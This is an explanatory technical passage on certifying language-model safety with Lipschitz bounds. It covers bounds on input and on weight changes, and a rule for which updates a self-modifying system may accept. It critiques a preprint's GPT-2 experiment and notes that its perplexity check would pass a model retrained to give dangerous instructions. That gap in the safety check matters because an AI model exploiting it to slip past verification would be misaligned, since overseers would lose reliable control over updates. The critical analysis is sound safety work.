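For a program that always picks the highest-scoring token, we can still certify that the reply stays exactly the same. Every step must keep its winner, so if L bounds the scores at every step, the radius is

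(smallest lead at any step) / (√2 L).

If two synonyms are nearly tied at just one position in a 500-token reply, this radius is almost zero, even though either synonym would be harmless. The certificate proves that the text is stable, which is much harder to meet than safety and doesn't imply it.

An engineer could instead train a classifier that reads the prompt's embeddings and gives a harm score. The score has a threshold and a measurable gap, so the usual formula applies. But the guarantee then covers only the score, which may be wrong.

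Defining the harmful region directly in embedding space has the same problem. The theorem in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* limits how fast a model's output can change as the embeddings change, but a safety proof would also need a boundary with every harmful text on one side. Examples of harmful text can help place that boundary but can't prove that no harmful text falls on the other side.

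### Bounds on changes to the weights

Developers often keep training language models after testing them. An input bound for the tested model doesn't cover the new one. For example, x and x + 100 both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a proof that the first function's outputs are safe doesn't apply to the second.

What we need is a bound on how fast the output changes with the weights. Let θ be the list of all trainable weights, θ₀ the verified version, and L_θ a number for which

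‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖ ≤ L_θ ‖θ − θ₀‖

for every input x in the verified region. This constant differs from the input constant. For f(x) = wx with inputs between −10 and 10, the input constant is |w|, while the weight constant is 10 whatever w is.

Newhouse and colleagues explain that when one part of a network feeds another, sensitivity to the first part's weights depends on the second part's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. In f(x) = v × w × x, for instance, a change in w reaches the output multiplied by v. Deep networks with large Lipschitz bounds for input changes therefore tend to have large bounds for weight changes too.

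Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, uses a weight bound to decide which updates a self-modifying system may accept. The basic example is a controller that steers a vehicle or robot through a fixed list of scenarios. With weights θ₀, its path always stays at least a distance m from every obstacle. If L_θ limits how far the path moves per unit of weight change, the rule accepts new weights θ whenever

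‖θ − θ₀‖ < r, where r = m / L_θ.

This is the extension proof with weights in place of inputs. The path moves by less than L_θ r = m, so it can't reach an obstacle. The accepted weights form a ball around θ₀, and the guarantee covers only the listed scenarios.

We can allow for new inputs as well by changing the weights and the input one after the other. If L is the old network's input constant and every new input lies within κ of a verified one, the new network is safe on those inputs when

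L_θ ‖θ − θ₀‖ + Lκ < output gap.

Here L_θ has to hold on the new inputs too. With a gap of 2, L = 100 and κ = 0.01, moving to the new inputs can reduce the gap by Lκ = 1, which leaves 1. If L_θ is 50, the weights may then move by less than 1/50 = 0.02.

After an accepted update of length s, the proof guarantees only a margin of m − L_θ s, which gives a new radius of r − s. The new ball lies entirely inside the old one, so repeated updates don't enlarge the region the proof covers. To keep improving beyond the first ball, a system needs a fresh verification to measure the margin at its new weights.

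### The GPT-2 experiment

Scrivens tested the rule on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, using LoRA. This method keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which here contained 147,456 numbers. After 30 training steps on Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity on held-out text was 16.3. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and 16.3 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

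In the experiment, an update counted as safe if the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed below 32.6, twice its starting value. This tests whether the model becomes much worse at predicting that text. It doesn't test for harmful replies, so a model retrained to give dangerous instructions could pass.

All 50 weight changes tested inside the ball were safe by this definition. Of the 100 tested outside it, 92 were safe and 8 were unsafe. Scrivens reports that the rule accepts 35.2% of safe updates, which matches 50/(50 + 92), the fraction of safe changes in the test that were inside the ball. That figure depends on how many changes the experiment sampled inside and outside the ball. With 100 safe samples inside instead of 50, it would have been 52%, so we can't infer from it what share of real training updates the rule would accept.

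The guarantee also depends on an estimated constant. Scrivens measured how perplexity changed along 100 random directions and multiplied the result by 5 for safety, giving 0.168. Sampling random directions is a poor way to find the steepest one in 147,456 dimensions. If perplexity were a linear function of the weights, its slope along a random direction would typically be 1/384 of the steepest slope. The largest of 100 such slopes would be about 1/140 of the steepest, so even after multiplying by 5, the estimate would be about 28 times too small. Training follows the gradient, so real updates are likely to move in much steeper directions than random ones.

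The ball in the experiment was smaller than the formula allows, which provides some protection if the Lipschitz constant was underestimated. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the estimated constant of 0.168 gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at half the length of θ₀, or 2.53. The smaller ball is valid as long as the true constant within it is at most 6.4, which is 38 times the estimate. That would be enough in the linear example, but perplexity isn't linear, and the experiment doesn't prove that the constant stays below 6.4.

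Scrivens claims an unconditional guarantee, based on calculated constants, only for up to 17,408 parameters. That is about 12% of the parameters trained in the GPT-2 test and 0.014% of those in the whole model.

The preprint also gives a formula for a transformer's weight constant. For GPT-2, it limits weight changes to a radius of 0.00018 per layer, enough for about 3.5 training steps. Even this radius appears too large. In the derivation, a change in one layer must be multiplied by the constants of all the later layers, but the reported radii for all four models in the table match 0.3 divided by the number of layers and by the layer's own constant, with no factor for the later layers. If each of the 11 layers after GPT-2's first could double a change, the first layer's radius would have to be 2,048 times smaller.
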